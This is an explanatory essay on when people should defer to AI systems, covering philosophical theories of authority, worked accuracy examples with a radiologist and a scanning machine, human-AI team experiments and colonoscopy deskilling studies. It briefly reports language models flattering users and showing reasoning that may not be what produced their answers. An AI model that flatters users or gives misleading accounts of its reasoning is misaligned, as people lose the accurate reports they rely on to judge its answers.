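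Kirby argues that Raz must give something up whether he keeps or drops the fourth condition, which requires that people be able to know who has authority. If he keeps it, people remain self-reliant, because their own judgment leads them to follow the authority. But Raz also defends governments that promote a good life among citizens with false beliefs about what a good life is, and Kirby thinks this defence works only without the condition. The same choice arises for machines, because without the condition a system could have authority over people who cannot tell that it is better than they are.

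### From commands to beliefs

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's theory from actions to beliefs. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, starts from the fact that nobody can check her own powers of thought without using them, so everyone has to trust herself to some extent. Consistency then requires a person to trust others who use the same powers as carefully as she does. She will judge some of them more likely than she is to find the truth. She should take such a person's belief as a reason that replaces her other reasons, if she conscientiously judges one of two things:

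- She is more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.
- She is more likely to get a belief that will survive her own later reflection.

Zagzebski thinks deferring in this way is part of governing oneself, because people use their own judgment to identify the authority. She counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*.

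Sarah Wright objects in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) that epistemic and political authority are too different for Raz's argument to carry over. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) reports Benjamin McMyler's observation that a driver can obey a speed limit she thinks is too low but can't believe a forecast she thinks is false. Another difference is that people often have to set their own reasons aside for a rule to do any good. If every skipper reconsiders the harbour rules, for example, boats collide. A forecast, however, is just as useful to someone who keeps her own evidence in mind. Pre-emption of belief therefore needs its own argument, and its defenders usually appeal to track records.

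Kerr and Millar (2019) make a similar argument about robots in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*. Citing the "normative pull of evidence", they argue that people should in some circumstances hand decisions over to robots that consistently outperform them. They regard such robots as experts rather than tools, and use four hypothetical cases to argue that an expert robot should sometimes have the final say even when there is disagreement. Their case is strongest when time is short and there is more information than a person can take in. The argument supports delegation, so a hospital could accept it even if the doctor on duty remained unconvinced by the robot's choice of drug. Kerr and Millar do not work out how reliable a robot must be before anyone delegates to it.

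The broadest version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Principle of epistemic deference*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, Leo and MichaelA, summarises his argument that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, and that humanity should therefore defer to its opinion "whenever feasible".

### The track record in numbers

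According to the track-record argument, if a source is right more often than you are, you do best to adopt its answer every time, because any compromise reintroduces some of your own mistakes.

Suppose a radiologist and a machine each say whether a scan shows a tumour. The machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the radiologist 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. On average, 100 scans turn out like this:

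| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

The radiologist and the machine disagree about 34 scans, and the machine is right about 27 of them, or 79 per cent. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she corrects 3.5 of its errors on average and introduces 13.5 of her own. Accuracy falls from the machine's 90 per cent to 80 per cent.

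The argument holds however the errors overlap, because with these two records the machine is right in at least three-quarters of disagreements. The best case for the radiologist is that she is right about all ten scans that the machine gets wrong. They would then disagree about 40 scans, and the machine would be right about 30 of them. If instead she is wrong whenever the machine is, the machine is right in every disagreement.

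A small lead in accuracy is a weaker reason to defer. Jäger doubts that someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the more accurate person is right in only about 53 per cent of the cases where they disagree.

A machine's greater accuracy is a reason to adopt its answer, but not to discard one's own evidence. Suppose that half of all scans show a tumour, and that the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the radiologist 70 per cent, whether or not there is a tumour. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If the machine reports a tumour and the radiologist sees none, the machine's report alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for a tumour, and the radiologist's alone gives 7 to 3 against. Together they give odds of 27 to 7 for a tumour, or 79 per cent. If both report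 a tumour, the odds are 21 to 1, or over 95 per cent. A radiologist who weighs both opinions ends up with the machine's answer every time, just as she would if she ignored her own, but she also knows which answers are less certain.

This can matter a great deal to patients. Suppose a further test would settle the question and is worth doing when the chance of error is above 15 per cent. A radiologist who weighs both opinions orders the test for the 34 scans on which she and the machine disagree, and catches seven of the machine's ten errors. A radiologist who lets the machine's verdict replace her own reasons puts the chance of error at 10 per cent for every scan, so she never orders the test.

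### When overriding pays

When two parties disagree about a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Overriding the machine therefore improves accuracy only in a group of cases where the person wins more than half of the disagreements. An average can hide such a group, as the surveyor's average hid the thatched cottages. Suppose that 100 scans in every 1,000 come from an old scanner whose pictures the machine reads badly:

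| Scans | Number | Machine right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| All other scanners | 900 | 840 | 620 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |

The overall records are the same as before. But if the radiologist judges the scans from the old scanner and leaves the rest to the machine, 920 of the 1,000 answers are right, which is more than either would get right alone.

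She has to be able to recognise the group of scans on which she will override the machine before she knows the answers. Nobody can pick out in advance the scans that the machine gets wrong, though she would do very well to override it on those. She can pick out the scans she feels sure about, but overriding the machine on them helps only if her confidence is a sign that she is right and the machine is wrong. She can find out by keeping a record of her overrides, and researchers have run trials of human–AI teams to see how well people choose when to override.

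### Giving an expert power of attorney

Counting right answers treats every mistake as equally bad, but some mistakes cost far more than others. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose a stricter test. To defer to an expert, they suggest, is to prefer that the expert's opinions and not one's own should settle any decision one might face, as if one had given the expert power of attorney. They prove that a person has this preference exactly when she meets a condition they call total trust:

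E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here π stands for the person's own probabilities, and E_π for the estimates based on them. X is any quantity she is unsure about, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, whatever that turns out to be. In words, if she learned only that the expert's estimate was at least *t*, her own estimate would be at least *t*. This has to hold for every quantity X and every number *t*.

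A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time can fail this test. Suppose it reports every verdict as certain. If the radiologist learned that it had reported a tumour, she would be only 90 per cent sure that there was one. Suppose also that treatment does one unit of good to a patient with a tumour and 19 units of harm to a patient without one, so it is worth giving only if the chance of a tumour is above 95 per cent. If she takes the machine's reports as certain, she will treat everyone it flags, with an average result of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19, a loss of one unit per patient. She would do better to treat nobody, even though she reads scans much less accurately than the machine.

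An expert can pass the test without being perfect. *Local Trust* describes Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure of something but can still be worth trusting with a decision. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 10, 75 or 95 per cent equally often, and it actually rains on 10, 70 and 95 per cent of those days. Before hearing the forecast, a friend must choose whether to let Alice decide about a bet that costs 72p and pays £1 if it rains. Alice will bet whenever she puts the chance at 75 or 95 per cent. The friend then loses an average of 2p on the 75 per cent days and gains an average of 23p on the 95 per cent days, which comes to a gain of 7p a day over all three kinds of day. Without a forecast, the friend thinks the chance of rain is 58 per cent and would never bet, so she should let Alice decide. But if she could hear the forecast first, she would do better still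 by refusing the bet on the 75 per cent days. Total trust can therefore justify delegating a decision to an expert without justifying pre-emption once her verdict is known.

A simpler principle would be to adopt whatever probability the expert has. Dorst and colleagues reject it because it fails for modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. If someone supposes that a particular set of opinions is the one to defer to, she is sure of something that a modest expert with those opinions doubts, so she can't share all the expert's opinions.

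Some philosophers therefore recommend adopting the opinions the expert would have on learning that it was the expert. But this revised principle, unlike total trust, allows people to defer to an anti-expert. Suppose either A or B is true, and the expert gives only a 20 per cent chance to whichever is true. A person who thinks the two equally likely would lose every even bet she let this expert choose. She can still satisfy the revised principle, because learning the expert's opinions would tell both her and the expert which is true.

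Dorst and colleagues also prove that totally trusting an expert amounts to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. The result depends on their broad interpretation of "reasonable". Someone may expect an expert to do better by one popular measure without totally trusting the expert. A benchmark score is usually one measure, so a machine's lead on a benchmark is not enough to justify letting it make one's decisions. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the result to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

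The theorem also limits what the expert can be like. Several sets of opinions might turn out to be the expert's. Whichever set the expert holds must be an average of the other sets it thinks might be the expert's and the opinions it would hold if it learned that it was the expert. The expert may therefore doubt itself, but only by moving towards those other sets. The person's own opinions must also be an average of the sets the expert might hold.

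Few people would give anyone power of attorney over everything. Dorst and colleagues note that one can trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

### Lange's alternative to pre-emption

Lange gives the name AI pre-emptionism to the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since some systems are more accurate than people and never get tired. But he rejects it because he thinks three familiar objections to deferring to people are more serious for machines:

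- **Uncritical deference.** An authority may lack a reason that a layperson has. A machine's impressive record can lead users to assume that it has already taken everything into account.
- **Entrenchment.** People in a misguided community may go on trusting its authorities. A system can also control what its users see, and it may not show the hesitation or inconsistency that gives a bad human expert away.
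- **Lost grounds.** A user gives up her own reasons and may get only an output in return. A doctor could end up with a diagnosis and no idea what supports it.

The first objection doesn't refute the track-record argument, because the record already includes cases in which the machine lacked information the user had, but it does show why she should keep looking for such cases. The other two apply better to a bare image classifier than to a chatbot, which can express uncertainty and give reasons, though those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

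Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the machine's output is a strong reason that the user combines with her own. His rule tells her to withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
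4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers. Lange thinks this will help experts keep their skills because they have to stay alert to the exceptions. He also thinks that it gives human oversight a purpose besides moral responsibility and that it explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system. He expects few current systems to qualify easily as authorities, though some narrow systems for reading medical images come close after rigorous clinical tests.

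### Pre-emption with exceptions

A pre-emptionist could accept most of this. Her view already allows the first exception, because authority is always relative to a domain. It allows the second because a source with a bad record no longer meets the condition of normal justification. As for the third, Jäger reports that Thomas Grundmann, who defends pre-emption, lets laypeople reject a claim if other authorities disagree, if it rests on a logical mistake, or if it has false implications for another subject. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, both views allow the patient to stop following the doctor's advice.

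The two views could differ on the fourth exception. Suppose the radiologist knows from the patient's notes that a surgeon left a metal clip in his lung, and the machine has only the scan. Under Lange's rule, she may decline to defer. A pre-emptionist can agree if the machine's authority covers only what is in the scan. Now suppose the machine did have the notes but missed the clip. Raz's version excludes reasons that the authority ought to have considered, so it seems to exclude the clip, whereas Lange would let the radiologist take it into account. Lange's answer is better, because the machine's general record doesn't make it sensible to ignore an error she can see.

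But suppose she has no new information and only thinks the machine gave too little weight to the shape of a shadow. None of the four exceptions applies, so she defers, just as a pre-emptionist would. Under this rule, her own reasons have little effect in ordinary cases, although Lange defines his view as one that combines them with the machine's output. The rule therefore yields nearly the same verdicts as pre-emption with exceptions. The larger practical difference comes from weighing the evidence every time, which allowed the radiologist to spot the 34 scans that needed a further test.

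The fourth exception could also apply so often that little would be left of the rule. Users can't see what an opaque system considered, so they can nearly always find it plausible that it missed something. A radiologist who overrode the machine whenever she had this thought would move back towards her own accuracy of 70 per cent. A safer policy would be to override it only for the kinds of reason that have proved right in more than half of past disagreements. She can also withhold deference without overriding the machine, and Lange suggests giving it the missing information and asking for a new assessment.

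Jennifer Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. The radiologist's case supports this. The radiologist's impression of an ordinary scan should affect how sure she is, while her knowledge of the clip may be enough to change the answer.

### Whether a machine can be an expert

Some philosophers deny that accuracy alone makes a machine an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, along with intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. On this account, a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it. The hybrid can be an expert and an authority, and people's obligations to rely on a superior source would apply to the hybrid, not the machine.

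The track-record argument does not require the more accurate source to be an expert. A thermometer has no understanding of heat, but a parent who wants to know whether a baby has a fever should trust its reading over the feel of her hand. Understanding matters more when that is what a person wants. As Jäger notes, one source may be the better authority for knowledge and another for understanding. A system that always gives the correct dose of a drug might be useless to a student who wants to know why the drug works.

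Understanding also helps an expert notice when a case is unlike those she knows. A system without it may answer unfamiliar cases just as confidently as familiar ones. This is a reason to test the system on unusual cases, but the tests could still show that it handles them better than people do.

A hybrid can also be less accurate than the better of its parts. If the radiologist overrides the machine in a random half of their disagreements, the pair is right 80 per cent of the time, and a patient who wanted the correct diagnosis would be better off with the machine alone. The hybrid becomes the better source when the radiologist knows which scans to take over.

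A related worry is that most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate something, and current AI systems probably have no intentions. Rico Hauswald responds by revising the concept of epistemic authority to include machines. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would keep the concepts unchanged and treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists use models. Philosophers could then ask when a layperson should rely on a system without first settling whether it has a mind. The approach is sensible as long as people remember where the comparison fails. A human specialist who can diagnose rare lung cancers can also recognise a broken arm, but a system trained only on lung scans may not be able to.

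### Recognising a superior one cannot check

A person can discover that a machine is better than she is without understanding how it works, if she later learns the right answers. The radiologist and the machine disagreed on 34 of the 100 scans, and the machine was right on 27 of those. A patient who knew nothing about medicine could make that count. If the two were equally good, the machine would do that well by luck only about once in 2,400 tries.

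This method fails if the right answers never become known, or become known too late to be useful. It also fails if the "right answers" are the opinions of senior radiologists, because a machine that detects a tumour they all missed will be marked wrong. A good record on questions that people can check may not carry over to harder questions that they can't. Bell points out that laypeople may also have to choose between AI systems that contradict each other. Grundmann's checks can expose a bad source, but a source that passes them isn't necessarily better than its rivals. Agreement between two systems is weak evidence if both learned from the same data.

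Placani doubts that people can reliably know when Raz's conditions hold, for three reasons. They may have grounds to act as if an authority were legitimate without grounds to believe it is. They may be unable to compare the value of a better result with the value of deciding for themselves. And what counts as a better result may be too vague. This last problem hardly arises for scans, since a later test can show whether there was a tumour. It is serious for a system that plans someone's retirement, because people can disagree about whether a quiet life near her grandchildren went better than a life of travel would have.

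Bostrom's principle assumes that the superintelligence is more likely to be right. People deciding whether to defer to an actual system would have to establish this, and also that the system tells them what it believes. Bell gives language models' tendency to flatter their users as one reason to be careful about relying on them. A system that told people what pleased them instead of what it believed would be a poor guide, however accurate its beliefs were. People would most want a superintelligence's opinion on questions they can't answer themselves, but they would have the fewest results to check it against on those questions, and perhaps none on questions of right and wrong.

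## What happens when people and machines decide together

Whether a radiologist improves on a more accurate machine depends on how well she chooses when to override it. Experiments can measure how well people make that choice, and psychologists were comparing human judgement with mechanical methods long before machines could read scans.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the first, a clinician makes a judgement from someone's test scores and life history. In the second, a clerk puts the same information into a formula. The formula did about as well as the clinician, or better, in all but one study. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl later found that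 the formula was almost never less accurate across 136 studies. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half the clinicians were not far behind.

This is good evidence for letting a formula combine information that has already been collected, but weaker evidence about who should collect it. A psychologist may notice in an interview, for example, that a patient is hiding how much he drinks, and the formula needs that information. The comparison also leaves out how most people now use AI, which is to look at its answer and then make up their own minds.

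### Whether pairs beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But on average the pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

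The averages hide a large difference between tasks. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI system:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, participants would have scored 73 per cent by accepting every answer the machine gave. Suppose their own errors were independent of the machine's, and they kept every answer on which the two agreed. They would then have disagreed with the machine on about 48 reviews in every 100, and the machine would have been right on about 33 of those. To score 69 per cent, they must have settled only 29 of the 48 correctly, which is more than the 24 expected from tossing a coin but fewer than the 33 from always accepting the machine's answer.

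For the bird photographs, at least one of the person and the machine would have been correct on 95 out of 100, again if their errors were independent. The pairs got 90 right, so participants were good at judging whether to trust themselves or the machine.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The other experiments fit this explanation. When people were more accurate than the AI system, the pair beat both the person alone and the system alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. This is the best evidence for sharing the decision. When the AI system was more accurate, the pair did much better than the person alone but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the system alone. This is the best experimental evidence for full deference, since people would have done better by accepting the machine's answers.

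The kind of task also mattered. Pairs' performance fell when they chose from a fixed set of options, as a doctor does when deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. It seemed to improve when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or a picture, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure. This may be because a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the machine to fill in the background, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

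Designers often try to improve human-machine pairs by having the system explain its answer or state how confident it is. Neither made a significant difference on average. This is surprising, because an accurate statement of confidence should help a person decide when to defer to the system. Perhaps the participants could not use these statements well, or the systems' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

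These experiments predate today's models. As machines improve, they will be more accurate than people at more tasks, and if the pattern holds, a person with the final say will more often make the result worse. But comparing a human-machine pair with the better of the two assumes that someone knows which is better, and a hospital that hasn't tested a system on its own patients doesn't know this. The analysis also excluded tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, and some of the most useful partnerships may involve such tasks.

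### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

Colonoscopy is one of these tasks. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps, growths on the lining that sometimes turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, but the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove.

Randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more precancerous polyps when they use polyp-detection software, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. Many of the extra polyps are tiny, and nobody yet knows whether finding them saves lives. The review also reports a 39 per cent increase in removals of a type of polyp whose removal does not prevent cancer. Counting polyps may therefore overstate how much the software helps patients.

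Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
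|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with little experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with long experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. These doctors' later figure of 36.3 per cent may not reflect a lasting benefit, because by then they were seeing older patients, who have more polyps, and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps.

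The study's results support sharing the work when the doctor is a beginner, but its design has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary practice over many months could have affected the results. The measure also depends on the doctor's own estimate of a polyp's size, and beginners may overestimate. This could be one reason they appeared to find more than experienced colleagues, even without the software.

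### Rejecting right advice

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have gained nothing because they were unwilling to use the software effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and false alarms can be exhausting. But the researchers did not count how often a doctor dismissed a box that marked a real polyp. Experienced doctors may instead have gained nothing because they already noticed nearly everything the software could show them.

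The hotel reviews are a clearer case of people giving a machine too little weight. Participants could have gained four percentage points just by accepting its answers. Outside an experiment, this mistake is easy to miss. If a doctor dismisses a correct warning, the patient goes home reassured, and any harm may not appear for years.

False alarms make doctors more likely to dismiss a correct warning. Suppose a system draws 20 boxes during an examination and only one contains a polyp. A doctor who dismisses every box without much thought will be right 19 times out of 20, and with each success she learns to look less carefully at the next one. Telling her to trust the machine more would not help much, but a system with fewer false alarms would, even if it missed slightly more polyps when tested alone.

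### Following wrong advice

People also accept advice they should reject. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants saw an AI system's medical recommendations with explanations, some of which contradicted known medical facts. A few participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". In separate experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the machine, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

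The participants who gave the machine the benefit of the doubt had some reason to. If the machine is usually right, a surprising answer may well reflect something the person has missed. But an explanation that contradicts an established fact is a specific sign of error, and under Lange's rule for deferring to AI, people should look for this kind of evidence.

An expert may also follow a machine's wrong advice to protect herself. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may feel pressure to agree with a system because they would have to defend overruling it if something went wrong. A hospital will encourage this if it investigates every mistaken override but never a mistaken agreement, and its doctors will appear to trust the system more than they do.

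### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now show users a series of steps, or a summary of them, before giving an answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this display encourages people to defer for bad reasons. Their argument has three stages:

1. The steps look like human deliberation, with phrases about assuming something and then reconsidering it. Users come to regard the system as something that thinks.
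2. This does not yet give them a reason to defer, since people think too and nobody lets just anyone calculate the dose of a drug. But many users also believe that machines are precise and objective. A system that seems to combine a machine's accuracy with human understanding looks superior to both.
3. Users then assume that a system which does well at one task will do well at others. For example, they might trust a program that detects pneumonia to recognise a rare lung disease it has never been tested on.

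The reasoning steps a model displays may not be the ones that produced its answer, and users often see only a short summary, which a smaller model may have written. Lack and colleagues therefore want companies to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They compare AI to a drug, which doctors can prescribe without knowing exactly how it works because trials have shown that it helps patients like theirs. Doctors could judge an AI system the same way.

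The comparison is a good one, but the proposal goes further than the evidence. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made little difference on average, which supports neither the expectation that they improve decisions nor the claim that they usually do harm. Most of those explanations came from older systems, so the reasoning that newer systems display may have a stronger effect. Displayed reasoning can also be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the machine works. If a system's steps include the wrong weight for a child, a nurse can spot the error more easily than if she saw only the dose. But she makes a mistake if she stops checking because the steps look neat.

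### Whether doctors lose their skill

Deferring to a machine can also make people worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

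Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

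The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Two of the centres also had unusually high detection rates at the start, and such rates tend to fall even if nothing else changes.

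Differences between the two groups of patients may also have affected the detection rate. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped show whether the doctors had become less careful.

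Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to the software's boxes might look around the screen less and forget to compensate on days when it is off. The Norwegian study supports this reading, since it found no significant decline after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors they tested had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They also mention a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

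The harm to patients is uncertain as well. Doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients, but the number of advanced adenomas they found, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, though the study was too small to support firm conclusions about such rare findings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this Polish study and calls it an early signal.

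The Polish results also make it harder to tell how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI increased the detection of adenomas by 8.1 percentage points. Those trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it, so they will overstate the benefit if exposure to AI makes doctors worse at working without it. A more sensible comparison for a hospital is with how well its doctors would do if they had never started using AI. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 22.4 per cent without it in the same months and 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The difference between the AI figure and the earlier one was not statistically significant, so the software may have made no difference at all.

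### High scores and easy questions

Tests of a machine's superiority can mislead in other ways. Lack and colleagues mention a review of studies claiming that AI outperforms clinicians. The review found that very few of the studies were designed in a way that could support the claim. Testers may also put each question to the machine only once, though a user may rely on it hundreds of times.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Each of the five could answer at least one version of every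 question, so they usually had the ability but did not use it reliably.

Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If a system gets each step of a job right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of completing four steps without a mistake, but only a 54 per cent chance of completing 20. A person who asks it one question may reasonably accept the answer, but a company that uses it for a 20-step process needs a way to catch errors.

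The figures do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because at least one model had got them wrong. People also make careless mistakes, so a fair comparison would also test people's consistency. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers involved seeing what was in an image, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. A user therefore has more reason to check a model's description of a photograph than its arithmetic.

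One advantage of inconsistency is that the user can detect it. If she asks a machine the same question twice and gets different answers, she knows that at least one is wrong. Repeating the question won't reveal a mistake that the machine makes every time.

A single score also doesn't show how often a machine guesses when it should answer "I don't know". Suppose two systems each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the other 20 wrong, while the second gets five wrong and answers "I don't know" to 15. They have the same score, but when the second system gives an answer, it is right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the first. The second is much safer to defer to, because people can see when they need to look elsewhere.

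### Choosing what to research

Machines can now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether they can also choose what scientists should work on. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers available in 2025, and the proposals were compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who compared proposals with the papers, without knowing which were which, rated the models' work lower. The gap was smallest in presentation and largest in how likely the research was to succeed.

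The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people tried and dropped many other ideas before publishing the ones in these papers. The experts gave their lowest ratings to proposals that no human paper resembled. This is some evidence against the models having had good ideas that nobody else had thought of, though experts can be wrong about unfamiliar ideas.

*rTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a new paper and asked them to propose five cheap experiments, predict the results and choose the best. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. Teams of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model, so adding more copies is unlikely to solve the problem. A laboratory could reasonably ask a model for a hundred ideas and have scientists pick which to pursue, but it might accept the same model's proof without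 argument once a computer had checked it.

### Dividing the work in advance

The evidence favours full deference to the machine when someone has to choose from a fixed set of answers, the machine has the same information as the person, and it has clearly done better on similar cases. It favours sharing the work when the person is more accurate, or when a beginner needs help with a job that the machine can't do alone. Writing, research and reading images include tasks of both kinds, so a single rule for a whole occupation would be too crude.

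An alternative is to decide beforehand which parts of the task the person and the machine will each do. The radiologist does this when she takes the scans from the old scanner and leaves the rest to the machine. She doesn't have to judge each disagreement as it arises, which the participants who read hotel reviews did badly. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected tried this. The pairs did better on average than either partner alone, but with so few results the gain could easily be chance.

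A fixed division leaves the radiologist with less practice on the scans she hands over. Regular days without the machine may not be enough to prevent this, since the Polish doctors had such days and their detection rate still fell. A more promising method is to have her record her own answer before she sees the machine's. This keeps her looking at the whole scan, and it gives the hospital a list of disagreements to check once the patients' later tests come back. Such measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing, take extra time, and Lack and colleagues note that people tend to prefer systems that don't make them think so hard.

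## Deferring on moral questions and ultimate goals

The argument from accuracy for deferring to machines depends on a record of right answers. A hospital can build such a record when its radiologists and its machine disagree, because later tests can show who was right. No test shows whether a judge's sentence was just, or whether a man should have put his father in a care home, so it is unclear whether the argument gives anyone a reason to accept a machine's verdict on questions like these.

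### Weizenbaum, Moor and the one forbidden decision

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who in the 1960s wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist, thought people should never give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists. He accepted that a computer might sometimes decide correctly, but he believed its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, so it would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought it was a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that people could not tell a computer.

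Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may understand an illness better than anyone in the village, and a computer that can never catch an infection may still be good at choosing the treatment. Moor also finds the word "bases" unclear, because it could mean the computer's inner workings or the reasons it gives. He thinks a computer might conceivably support its judicial sentences with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Whether one ever will is an empirical question, and he thought nobody knew the answer in 1979.

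Moor distinguishes decisions with clear standards from decisions with fuzzy ones. Betting on a horse has a clear standard, because the horse either wins or loses, so someone who keeps picking winners is competent even if he can't explain his choices. Choosing a career or grading an essay has fuzzy standards. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can read her reasons for them. Moor's example of a computer that passed this kind of test is MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It used over 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones it had applied. Experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, but in an early evaluation they found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

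However, reasons are weaker evidence of competence than a record of success. A fluent system could write equally good justifications for giving the same essay a B or a C, so neither justification would show that the system can grade.

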